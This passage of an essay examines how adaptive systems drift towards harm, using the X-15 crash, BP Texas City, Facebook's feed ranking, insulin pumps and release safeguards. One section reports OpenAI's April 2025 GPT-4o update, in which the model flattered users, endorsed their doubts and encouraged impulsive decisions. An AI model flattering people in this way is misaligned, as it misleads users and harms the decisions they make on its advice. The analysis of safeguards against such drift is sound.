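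Facebook disputed the conclusions more than the numbers. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", that Facebook had run three tests before launch, and that it continually updated the formula. The first claim has some support, because Digital Trends' *Facebook is changing the way it ranks posts* reported, well before MSI, that Facebook was giving reactions more weight than likes about a year after introducing reactions. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, which is why Facebook had a team to reduce the harm.

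In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Facebook's reply to the newspaper's series, Clegg (2021) denied that the company ignored inconvenient research. He accused the reporters of quoting selectively and argued that some proposed fixes have drawbacks greater than their benefits, but he did not discuss the weights. In written answers to the US Senate some months earlier, Facebook (2021) said that it did not evaluate employees on any single goal or metric. That may well be true, but Facebook could still have had a rule against launching changes that lower MSI.

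### Selective disclosure and missing comparison groups

Accounts like these are good evidence that a failure happened and how, but poor evidence of how common such failures are, because someone chose what to publish. Cursor described two failures it had already fixed, and could not have described any it had not found. Google announced savings, and Haugen's documents came from a critic. Clegg therefore had a reasonable point about selection, although Facebook could have addressed it by releasing more of its research.

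Because the public records are a selection, even simple facts remain unsettled. Hagey and Horwitz describe tests from August 2018 in which time spent on the platform fell. Metz describes a 2019 note that lists time spent looking at news feeds among the measures that rose. Both accounts could be right, since they cover different measures and periods, but outsiders cannot check.

The lack of a comparison group is the more serious problem for claims about society. Hagey and Horwitz cite a finding that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43 per cent in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017. The count begins before the ranking change and in the middle of a national crisis, so it is very weak evidence about the ranking's effect. The ranking did vary somewhat between countries. Facebook found in April 2018 that MSI was reducing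 the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September it was using a different mix, with more video, in 11 countries. But it picked those countries because of how people there used the site, and whatever caused those habits could also have caused any difference in their politics.

Alternating controllers by day, as Luo and colleagues did, would not have worked either. They could discard two hours of data after each handover and treat the rest of the day as a fair test of one controller, but a political party that has rebuilt its campaign around attacks will not return to its old style of posting every other day.

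## Accident and incident investigations

Accident investigators work backwards from a known outcome. They can often establish the order of events to the second, and can question people and examine equipment, which outsiders could not do with Facebook's feed. Their records include both kinds of failure. An experimental aircraft's controller drove itself into oscillation, while an oil refinery and a language model each scored better on the measures people were watching while something more important got worse.

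### How the MH-96 set its gain

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 bomber carried it to about 45,000 feet and released it for a flight of around 12 minutes. On its highest flights, it climbed above almost all of the atmosphere and fell back into it at several times the speed of sound. Its tail surfaces steered it well in dense air but hardly at all near the peak of these flights, where small rockets were used instead.

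One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, carried an adaptive controller called the MH-96, made by Honeywell. It converted the pilot's stick movement into a desired rate of rotation and moved the tail surfaces by roughly

deflection = k × (desired rate − actual rate).

A higher gain k makes the aircraft follow the command more closely, but if the product kL is too large, delays in the machinery turn the corrections into oscillation. Here L is how strongly each degree of control-surface deflection turns the aircraft. The *critical gain*, at which oscillation begins, is therefore roughly proportional to 1/L. If the surfaces become 20 times as effective during the descent, the critical gain falls to about a twentieth of its earlier value.

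The MH-96 searched for the critical gain in flight. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the gain rose automatically until the loop began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability. A *gain changer* measured the size of this oscillation and adjusted the gain to keep it below a preset level. Dydek (2007), in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, reconstructs the rule for a simulation. A filter picks out the frequencies at which instability would appear, and the gain changer computes

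y = size of the filtered control signal − threshold.

The controller's gain rose when y was negative and fell when y was positive. A distance limit on this adaptation kept the gain between a minimum and a maximum, and a rate limit let it rise only slowly but fall quickly, which was the safer direction.

The small oscillation was only an indirect sign of how close the loop was to instability. Turbulence, electrical noise or a sharp command from the pilot could add to the signal and push the gain down even when the loop was stable. Slack in the mechanical linkage kept small movements from reaching the surfaces, so the gain drifted above its critical value until a larger disturbance took up the slack and the controls shook.

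Saturation was more dangerous because a large command could drive the electronics to their limit, where the signal stays flat and a small oscillation no longer shows. The gain changer, detecting no oscillation, raised the gain. NASA describes two flights on which this led to a brief loss of roll control. On one of them, the pilot commanded modest pitch and some roll while the pitch gain was at its maximum, far above the critical value. The controller then commanded the control surfaces to move faster than the hydraulics could drive them. At the surfaces' top speed of 26 degrees per second, a swing of 30 degrees takes at least 1.15 seconds, however fast the command changes. This lag destabilised the loop further, and the oscillation grew until the surfaces were moving at top speed all the time. Since the same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, the pitch oscillation left no surface movement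 available for roll control.

### The last flight of the X-15-3

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the X-15-3 up for its 65th flight, numbered 3-65-97. A minute after launch, at 10:31:07, an electric motor in a wingtip pod began to arc. The motor drove an experimental probe that had never operated on a high-altitude flight. Managers had not required environmental tests of such equipment because they did not consider it critical to flight. The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for 2 minutes and 46 seconds. Warning lights for the flight computer and instruments came on, and the pitch and roll dampers disengaged. This timeline comes from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr.

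During this time Adams rocked the wings for an experiment, exceeding the planned angles, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. He had switched his main attitude indicator to the less familiar of its two modes. At 10:33:05 he took direct control of the small rockets with a separate stick. He did not correct the drift, and his inputs from then on were consistent with the display's normal mode, so he may have misread it.

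The flight controller on the ground was following the aircraft's path on a screen, which didn't show which way the nose was pointing, and told Adams he was looking "real good". After the accident, the investigation board recommended putting a heading indicator in the control room, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*.

At 10:33:39 Adams reported that the controls felt "squirrelly", and at 10:34:01 he reported that he was in a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin 29 seconds later in an inverted dive. Within another seven seconds the MH-96 had entered a *limit cycle*, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the tail surfaces from one end of their travel to the other at top speed. The aircraft was falling into rapidly thickening air. It began to break up 17 seconds after the oscillation started, and Adams died.

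### How far the adaptive part was to blame

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky tried to reproduce the accident in a computer simulation. They had no recorded flight data, so they took the sequence of events from the radio transcript. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, starting 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the peak, spun and developed a limit cycle. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller whose design rests on a stability proof, the simulated aircraft completed the flight. They concluded that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller.

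The simulation shows only that a sudden, severe fault could have defeated the MH-96, and the 80 per cent figure is an assumption. The simulated fault was also permanent, whereas the real disturbance ended eight seconds before Adams reported the spin. The real oscillation began after the aircraft recovered from its spin, but the simulated aircraft never recovered. The modern controller also had an advantage in the test, because its designers had built it to cope with partly ineffective control surfaces.

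Dydek's thesis leaves out the notch filter, which may matter as much. This electronic filter kept the structure's own vibrations out of the control loop, and the thesis omits it because the simulated aircraft is rigid. NASA reports that in the real aircraft the filter's delay caused limit cycles, and the engineers had to compromise between these and structural vibration. The simulation therefore cannot show how much the filter contributed to the final oscillation. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky are more cautious in the abstract of *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), where they describe how the controller and aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

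NASA later re-examined the accident. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) tried to answer the remaining questions about the control system and how it interacted with the people involved. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) used reconstructed flight data and simulation, and described the controller's behaviour as part of a wider failure of electrical power, flight control and instruments.

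Barshi and colleagues think the accident began because of the untested equipment and because neither the aircraft's design nor ground control alerted Adams. They think ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it when the malfunctions appeared. They attribute the break-up itself to the MH-96, whose oscillation produced the destructive loads. Adams should have disengaged the system when he switched to manual control of the rockets, and they believe this would probably have prevented the oscillation.

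NASA's 1971 account differs slightly, attributing the break-up to motions left over from the spin, which continued because the saturated controller could no longer damp them. The original accident board put more weight on the pilot, judging that he had confused two indications and turned the aircraft sideways. These accounts disagree mostly about the first four minutes. They leave little doubt that the controller at least prevented a recovery in the last half-minute, although nobody can say whether a fixed-gain X-15 would have survived the same dive.

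This was loop instability, and the MH-96 already had several limits. Slower adaptation would not have helped, since the gain needed to fall quickly. A lower maximum gain would have reduced the danger, but it would also have weakened the strong damping in thin air that pilots valued. The most promising remedy was an automatic switch to fixed gains whenever the signals saturated, like the "safety net" that Rohrs and colleagues later asked for. The X-15-3 already carried fixed-gain channels in parallel with the adaptive ones, and the fixed gains were below the critical level in dense air. Staff could also have ended the flight at the first warning lights, without changing the controller.

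The system's other flights went well. Over the whole programme, NASA counted only two persistent electronic failures that affected its performance, and the pilots noticed only one of them. The pilots generally preferred the X-15-3 for re-entry and rated it about the same as the fixed-gain aircraft in other phases of flight. The gain was often well away from its critical value, but this usually had no consequences.

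One fatal accident in 65 adaptive flights is compatible with a true rate of about 0.04 to 8 per cent. The fixed-gain aircraft had none in the other 134 flights. If all 199 flights were equally risky, the chance that the single fatal accident would fall on an adaptive flight was 65/199, or about one in three. The accident record alone is therefore weak evidence against adaptive control, and the case against the MH-96 rests on what investigators know about its mechanism. NASA has not abandoned adaptive control, and its *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes a control system for the Space Launch System rocket that borrows from the X-15's.

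### Texas City and the drift towards a boundary

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators were restarting a unit after maintenance and overfilled a distillation tower. A faulty instrument showed the liquid below 10 feet and falling while it was actually rising to about 158 feet. Flammable liquid overflowed into an old vent stack that was open to the air, and the vapour ignited. The dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers close to the stack.

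In its final report of 2007, the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, also examined decisions made years earlier. In 1999 BP's leadership had asked its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25 per cent, and it challenged them to cut another 25 per cent for 2005. The central training department at Texas City had shrunk from 28 people to eight. In 2002 the refinery passed up a chance to replace the stack with a flare, which would have burned off escaping vapour. The board concluded that cost-cutting, lack of investment and pressure for production had weakened *process safety*, the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions.

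Meanwhile the personal injury rate was low and improving. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, examined BP's five US refineries and reported in January 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety. Most recorded injuries are things like falls and strained backs, which a site can reduce with handrails and better footwear while its pressure vessels corrode.

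The absence of an explosion is also weak evidence of safety. Suppose the annual chance of an explosion rises tenfold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The chance of five years without one falls only from 99.5 per cent to 95.1 per cent, so five such years are little help in telling which risk a plant faces. A manager who cuts maintenance sees the saving in the next quarter's accounts and will most likely see no explosion for years.

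Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described this kind of drift in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). His model places work within three boundaries, beyond which the organisation becomes economically unviable, the workload becomes unacceptable, or accidents happen. Managers push the work away from financial failure, and workers look for ways to save effort. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the accident boundary. Where a plant has several layers of protection, weakening one has no visible effect as long as the others hold, so people can use up the safety margin without noticing.

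Ordinary variation also makes the drift hard to see. In an invented example, a plant's conditions move 2 units a week at random, towards or away from the boundary, and cost pressure adds an average of 0.2 units a week towards it. The drift in any one week is a tenth of the random change. Over four years, however, the drift moves the plant about 42 units, while the random changes typically move it about 29.

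Rasmussen proposed making the boundary visible and teaching people how to work near it. He doubted that a wider margin would last, because the same pressures tend to erode it. His doubt also applies to distance limits in organisations, such as a minimum level of staffing or inspection, which work only if the people under pressure to save money cannot waive them.

The comparison with an adaptive controller has limits. Many managers with different aims and information made BP's cuts over several years, without following a single adaptation law, and some of the refinery's problems predated BP's ownership. A feed adjusts its ranking to raise clicks, but these managers adjusted the refinery mainly to meet cost targets and used its injury rate as reassurance that this was safe. Unlike a controller, they could also have acted on information outside the metrics. Before the explosion, consultants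 and auditors had told BP about serious safety problems at Texas City, and employees had expressed fear of a catastrophe.

The Baker panel said it lacked the information to conclude whether BP had ever intentionally withheld resources from safety projects to save money. Mistaken confidence in the injury rate could have led BP to much the same decisions without any such intention.

With those reservations, Texas City resembles a case of proxy divergence, since costs and recorded injuries improved while the risk of an explosion grew. BP had audits and people with the authority to stop unsafe work, but neither effectively limited the cuts. Slower cuts alone would have delayed the harm. Measures of process safety, such as overdue inspections, alarms out of service and small leaks, would have shown more of the decline, and could have helped prevent the explosion if a bad result had been enough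 to halt a start-up or a round of cuts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The update made the model noticeably *sycophantic*. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how the update passed the company's checks.

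OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each with new training followed by a decision to launch. Because the model changed through these updates rather than by learning continuously from its users, the staff who decided on each release were part of the adaptive controller, along with the model and its training.

Several reward signals scored the model's answers during training, and the April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included changes involving the model's memory of users and more recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

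Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In an invented example of how this can happen, the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while each of two new signals scores the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weights in the total reward | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 75% primary, 25% one new signal | 0.725 | 0.60 |
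| 50% primary, 25% each new signal | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Either addition alone leaves the candid answer ahead, but both together put it behind. A limit on the size of each change would not catch this reversal unless somebody also tested the combination.

OpenAI tested the combined model before launch. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who talked to the model said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, even though the company had discussed the risk for some time and had instructed the model to avoid it in its published principles. OpenAI's only grounds for holding back the update were the staff's impressions, and it decided to launch.

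OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the 27th the company knew that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night staff changed the *system prompt*, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced the problem without retraining. On Monday the 28th they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

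This was a clear case of proxy divergence, although the evidence about its causes is limited. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed. The company also chose what to disclose, but it had little reason to invent the testers' doubts, because they make its decision look worse.

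OpenAI had a human checkpoint and a working rollback. The rollback ended the exposure within days, but it could not reverse what people had done on the model's advice. The checkpoint failed at least partly because the people making the decision gave more weight to the A/B test than to qualitative concerns. A slower release would have exposed fewer people before the problem was discovered, but it might also have produced fewer of the reactions that revealed it. A sycophancy test that could block a release would have addressed the problem more directly. OpenAI promised to add such tests and said it would also let qualitative concerns block a launch even when A/B results looked good.

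In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would put heavy weight on long-term user satisfaction. That measure would still miss the harm to someone who remains grateful for a year to a model that encouraged a bad decision. To detect such harm, the developer needs to measure whether the advice was good, which even a very satisfied user may be unable to judge.

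### Hindsight and the missing successes

Warnings are easy to pick out once the outcome is known. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to judge an outcome as more predictable than it was. OpenAI did not report how often testers have doubts about updates that turn out well, so we can't judge how useful the testers' doubts about GPT-4o were as a warning, even though they now look like the most important evidence the company had.

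Suppose that 50 in 1,000 updates are harmful, and that testers doubt 80 per cent of the harmful updates and 20 per cent of the harmless ones. They would then doubt 40 harmful updates and 190 harmless ones, so blocking every doubtful update would stop nearly five good updates for each bad one. That could still be the right policy, because postponing a good update by a week does little harm compared with what a harmful one may do to millions of people. But this ratio means that overruling the testers was a less obvious mistake at the time than it seems now.

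The X-15 evidence needs the same caution. Barshi and colleagues list the signs of trouble that reached the ground, including erratic telemetry and a colleague's report of a control problem. They don't list what else the controllers were attending to, or show how often the controllers had received similar signs on flights that ended safely. However, testing the probe before the flight might have revealed the arcing without anyone having to interpret a confusing situation in real time.

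Accident reports are also subject to *selection bias*, because investigators usually start work only after something has gone badly wrong. A human checkpoint that stops a bad release or a dangerous start-up prevents the accident that would have prompted a report, so a collection of accidents contains mostly checkpoints that failed. In all three cases, someone could have intervened and didn't, or raised a concern that others overruled, but this doesn't show that human checkpoints seldom work. The same bias affects the evidence on rate limits and distance limits.

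Records of near misses and uneventful operation can correct some of this bias. NASA's 65-flight record is valuable because it shows both the MH-96's benefits and the two earlier losses of roll control, which had already revealed the dangerous mechanism. Texas City could have had a similar record. The Chemical Safety Board found that the same vent stack had eight serious releases between 1994 and 2004, and that liquid levels were high during most of the tower's earlier start-ups, which BP had not investigated as near misses.

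## Technical and legal limits on adaptation in use today

Limits that work seldom appear in accident reports, so they are easier to find in systems that are operating normally. Two adaptive controllers now in use, one on a NASA rocket and one in an insulin pump, combine several of the limits discussed so far.

### A multiplier on a rocket's controller

The Space Launch System (SLS) is NASA's rocket for flights to the Moon. Engineers design its main flight controller before launch, with a table of gains for each phase of the ascent. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) describes an adaptive component that multiplies this controller's commands by a number k. The commands are unchanged when k = 1 and 50% stronger when k = 1.5.

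Orr and VanZwieten, in *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles*, published the original adaptation law in 2012. With their limits filled in, it becomes

k′ = a·e²·(2 − k)/1.5 − α·y·(k − 0.5) − β·(k − 1),

where a, α and β are positive constants. The first term raises k when the rocket strays from the response of a reference model, with e measuring the error. The second lowers k when the commands contain rapid oscillation, whose smoothed strength is y. Such oscillation can mean that the controller is shaking the rocket's structure or its sloshing fuel. The third is a leakage term, as in sigma-modification, that pulls k back to 1. With the published β of 0.05 per second, a multiplier of 1.5 would fall to about 1.18 within 20 seconds once the other two terms went quiet.

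The equation itself sets the distance limits, because its first term vanishes at k = 2 and its second at k = 0.5, so k can't leave that range. Both numbers come from the fixed controller's stability margin, since designers usually require that a rocket's gain could double or halve before the loop became unstable (a margin of 6 decibels either way). At either limit, the multiplier would use up the whole margin but should not destabilise a rocket that matches its model. It could destabilise a rocket that differs from its model, so the law also needs a term that reacts to oscillation.

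A loop that is stable at every fixed gain in a range can still become unstable if the gain changes within that range at the wrong moments. VanZwieten and colleagues report a two-year assessment that tested for this with the circle criterion, a mathematical stability check that covers changing gains. A Lyapunov proof covered the error and leakage terms in a modified version of the law. Nobody knew of a stability proof for the oscillation term, so the engineers used an approximate method that treats an oscillation as a pure sine wave. The version that flew clips the sum of the three terms to fixed limits and then filters it, which slows changes in k and so acts as a soft rate limit.

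The design descends from the MH-96 but does not search for the edge of instability. Orr and VanZwieten explain that its digital filters are immune to the saturation that made the older system adapt incorrectly.

The designers tried the adaptive controller on ten simulated flights, using a model of the pitch axis alone. In four of them, the fixed controller lost control of the rocket and the adaptive version kept it. In one of these four, the aerodynamic moment was three times its expected value during a strong wind shear, and k rose towards 1.5. In another, the rocket's first bending vibration was 30 per cent slower than the model predicted and twice as strong at the sensor, and k dropped almost to 0.5. The designers chose these cases to show what the system could do, but used the same settings for all ten. In 2013 the software also controlled an F/A-18 jet, made to respond like the much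 slower rocket, on 95 simulated ascents. In later simulations, adaptation added an average of 5 decibels of gain margin.

The rocket first flew on 16 November 2022, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission. According to VanZwieten and colleagues, k generally stayed within 10 per cent of 1, except in yaw between 110 and 130 seconds after launch, when the two boosters burned out slightly unevenly. Roll was more active than expected, probably because of friction in the engine mountings, which the pre-flight models omitted.

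This is good evidence that the adaptive part does no harm on a normal flight, which was one of the designers' two aims. It is hardly any evidence that the controller can save a rocket in trouble, which was the other, because the controller had so little to do on that flight. The launch of four astronauts on 1 April 2026 (NASA, 2026) did not test such emergencies either. VanZwieten and colleagues name three rockets lost between 1994 and 1998 that a feature like this might have saved, but that is the developers' own judgement.

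### An insulin pump that re-estimates its wearer's needs

People with type 1 diabetes must take insulin to keep their blood glucose from rising, but too much insulin can make their glucose dangerously low within hours. The Omnipod 5, made by Insulet, is a small pump worn on the skin that takes readings from a glucose sensor. Its inner loop predicts glucose 60 minutes ahead and every five minutes raises, lowers or pauses the *basal* insulin, the background supply between meals. Each time the wearer replaces the disposable pump, or Pod, usually after 72 hours, the outer loop calculates a new *adaptive basal rate* from the insulin that the person has been using. The inner loop runs 864 times between updates that are 72 hours apart.

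Accounts differ on how far back the data used in the calculation goes. *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, a position statement by two international diabetes societies, describes a fading memory of six days. *Automated insulin delivery (AID) systems, physical activity and sports*, a German and Austrian guideline, says the calculation gives most weight to the last four or five Pods, or 12 to 15 days. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* gives the same number of Pods.

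The difference matters because the average acts as a rate limit. Suppose an illness raises someone's use from 40 to 60 units a day, and the calculation weights every Pod equally (the real rule is more complex). An average over five Pods rises by 4 units with each Pod change and takes 15 days to catch up, while an average over two rises by 10 units and takes six days. The wearer can get more insulin sooner than that because the inner loop reacts within minutes.

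The inner loop has its own cap, which Insulet's *The Omnipod 5 algorithm* puts at four times the adaptive rate. If that rate is 1 unit an hour, the pump can automatically deliver at most 4 units an hour. If the rate rises to 1.5, the cap rises to 6. Because the cap rises with the adaptive rate, something else has to stop that rate from climbing. *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes* notes that the system does restrict how high the adaptation can go.

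Doses that the wearer requests, for example before a meal, have separate limits. Insulet's *Omnipod 5 Technical User Guide* gives the largest single dose as 30 units, and the wearer can choose a lower maximum. The built-in calculator may increase the part of the dose meant to correct high glucose by up to 30 per cent when glucose is rising quickly, and may remove that part completely when glucose is falling quickly. It can therefore make larger changes in the safer direction, just as the MH-96 reduced gain faster than it raised it.

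If sensor readings stop for more than 20 minutes, the system may enter a limited mode in which the pump delivers the lower of the adaptive rate and a preprogrammed rate. This is a sensible fallback for missing data. It does not protect against a sensor that keeps sending plausible but wrong readings, because those readings do not trigger the limited mode.

Insulet recently loosened one of the limits. Close Concerns, a diabetes industry news service, reports that the pump used to make wearers leave automated mode after several hours at maximum delivery. Under an updated algorithm, it prompts them to check their glucose instead. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the update, as Patient Care's *FDA Clears Omnipod 5 Algorithm Updates, Adding 100 mg/dL Target Glucose Option* reported in December 2025.

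The evidence that the pump works is better than the evidence for the rocket, because the pump's adaptation is in constant use. The usual measure is *time in range*, the share of the day with glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. *Closed-loop therapy* describes a randomised trial in adults in which time in range was 61 per cent with the Omnipod 5 and 44 per cent in the control group, a difference of about four hours a day. *Impact of Omnipod 5 automated insulin delivery on continuous glucose monitoring metrics* found a median rise of 16 percentage points in routine use. The share of people who met the target for limiting low glucose also rose, from 74 to 85 per cent. That study had no randomised control group, and people with the poorest control beforehand gained most, so part of the rise may be recovery from an unusually bad period.

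Serious harm was rare in the trials submitted to the FDA. The clearance summary, reproduced by Innolitics, lists three cases of severe low glucose, none attributed to the system. It also lists one case of ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, with a suspected fault where the insulin enters the skin.

None of these results shows how much the cap or the three-day interval contributes, because no group used the same pump without them. Time in range is also a proxy for the long-term goal of avoiding damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves, which takes years to appear. Clinicians track low glucose separately because time in range counts an hour at a dangerously low level the same as an hour slightly above the range.

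### Run-time assurance

The pump's limited mode is a simple case of *run-time assurance*. Because engineers cannot prove the complex controller safe, they add a monitor and a simpler, verified controller. When the monitor detects that the system is approaching a safety boundary, it switches control to the simpler controller. Lui Sha and other researchers developed the idea in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture. ASTM International adopted it for unmanned aircraft in its 2017 standard F3269, and a 2021 revision covers aircraft more generally.

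Take a drone that must not cross a fence. A learned controller flies it, and the backup can only brake. If the drone approaches at speed v, brakes at a rate b, and takes a time T to notice the danger and react, the monitor must take over at a distance of at least

vT + v²/(2b).

A drone travelling at 15 metres per second, with braking of 3 metres per second squared and a delay of half a second, needs 45 metres to stop. At half the speed it needs about 13 metres. The monitor can trigger braking based on this distance, regardless of why the drone is heading for the fence.

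For more complicated systems, engineers can use a Lyapunov function V like the one in the proof for adaptive control. They show that V never rises under the backup controller, and find a level c such that every state with V ≤ c is safe. The monitor switches to the backup controller before V can exceed c. As long as the plant behaves as the proof assumes, the system stays safe whatever the learned controller does and however fast it adapts. Run-time assurance therefore limits the states the system can reach rather than the changes the controller can make to itself.

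The guarantee depends on timing. In the drone example, every additional second of delay requires another 15 metres. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of large models on robots and other small devices, lists competition for a shared processor among the causes of unstable control, which is a good reason to give the monitor its own processor. The survey also notes that some robot controllers choose actions only once or twice a second, too slowly for many tasks, and recommends separating fast control from slower reasoning.

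The automatic ground collision avoidance system on the F-16 fighter is a monitor and backup controller in service. It predicts the aircraft's path over a terrain map and, if a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, rolls the wings level and pulls up. The US Air Force credits it with saving several pilots. The untrusted controller here is the pilot, who may be unconscious, but the monitor and backup would work the same way with a learned controller.

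A monitor can hand over control in time only if the boundary is defined and can be measured before the system crosses it. The ground is unusually easy to use as a boundary because everyone agrees where it is and a computer can measure the distance to it. In the office building, a humidity sensor in the storeroom and a limit of 60 per cent would have prevented the mould, although someone would first have had to identify humidity as a risk. The controller could still have saved energy by bringing in less fresh air. Facebook would have had a harder task, because there is no agreed level at which a feed becomes too divisive, and the best evidence of division took months of surveys to collect.

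### Staged release and rollback

As a further protection, developers of software with many users usually release each new version gradually and keep the old one ready to restore. To do this reliably, they need to store each version's learned weights together with its instructions, filters and input processing, because a change to any of these can change how the model behaves.

Next, a small group, perhaps 1 per cent of users, gets the new version while software monitors it for signs of trouble. The developers should write down in advance what will stop the release, since it is easy to explain away a bad number after seeing it. Suppose the ordinary version fails in 1 session in 1,000 and a faulty version fails in 2 in 1,000. Over 10,000 sessions, the expected number of failures is 10 for the ordinary version and 20 for the faulty one. A rule that halts the release at 18 failures would stop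 a good version only about 1.4 per cent of the time, but it would miss the faulty one about 30 per cent of the time. With 40,000 sessions and a threshold of 55 failures, the rule would almost never miss the faulty version.

A small first group exposes fewer people but requires a longer wait or a weaker test. The wait also makes staged release a rate limit. If each version must spend a week in stages before the next can start, about four at most can reach everyone in a month, compared with up to 144 on Composer's five-hour cycle. Stop conditions catch only the problems they measure, and OpenAI's test of the GPT-4o update did not measure sycophancy.

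The last requirement is a rollback procedure that the developers have rehearsed. For a learned model, this means keeping a saved copy. Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, argues that once training has changed a model's shared weights, nobody can reliably recover the original behaviour without such a copy, because reversing the training means searching for the old weights among a vast number of possibilities. This mostly restates the fact that overwritten information is lost, but it is a reason not to rely on "training out" a bad change later. Konduru's alternative is to freeze the original weights and keep everything learned afterwards in a separate component. Removing that component restores the original model exactly, but returning to any later version still requires a saved copy of that version.

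Even a perfect copy restores only the controller. It does not repair worn equipment, and users may have left or changed their behaviour for months, as Bing's did. Insulin pumps have a similar limit on a shorter timescale, because stopping delivery does not remove insulin already in the body. Insulet lets wearers set how long the system assumes a dose keeps working, from two to six hours. If someone discards a Pod before the system has confirmed a dose, the dose calculator stays off for that whole period because the amount of insulin still active is unknown.

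The data produced by a bad version are easier to overlook. If a faulty sensor makes the pump deliver 60 units a day instead of 40 until the next Pod change, a new sensor fixes the readings, but the extra insulin stays in the history that the system uses to calculate the next adaptive rate. With five equally weighted Pods, the average would be 44 instead of 40, and the effect would last up to 15 days. Similarly, a feed that returns to last month's ranking but trains on last week's clicks can relearn the fault. Developers can reduce this risk by recording which version produced each piece of data and leaving out the bad version's data, but they can't recall copies that other people have already used.

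### What American and European rules limit

Regulators have to decide when a system that changes itself becomes a different product. The FDA, for example, cleared the Omnipod 5 insulin pump as a product that adjusts its dosing rate with every Pod, so those adjustments need no further approval. Changing the algorithm that calculates the doses required a new clearance.

In December 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers of devices that use machine learning to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with their applications. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without applying again. Under the agency's guidance, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, a plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. The guidance covers both automatic and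 manual updates, and recommends limiting a plan to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

A plan therefore limits how far a device can change, within bounds that the manufacturer proposes and the agency accepts, but sets no general limit on how fast. If each update is compared only with the previous version, small declines can add up. Comparing each update with the authorised version, which stays fixed, makes the total decline visible. The statute requires a fixed reference of this kind only when a company seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to an existing one. The company must then use the version of the existing device that preceded any changes under a plan.

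The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check a system must pass before sale. Changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial, even if the system makes them by learning in use. Article 15(4) requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This directly addresses contaminated training data, but gives no figure for how much feedback is acceptable. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee, override and stop a system, but sets no limit on how much the system may change between inspections.

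These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, and 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems. The high-risk class mostly excludes news feeds and general chatbots, the systems most prone to proxy divergence.

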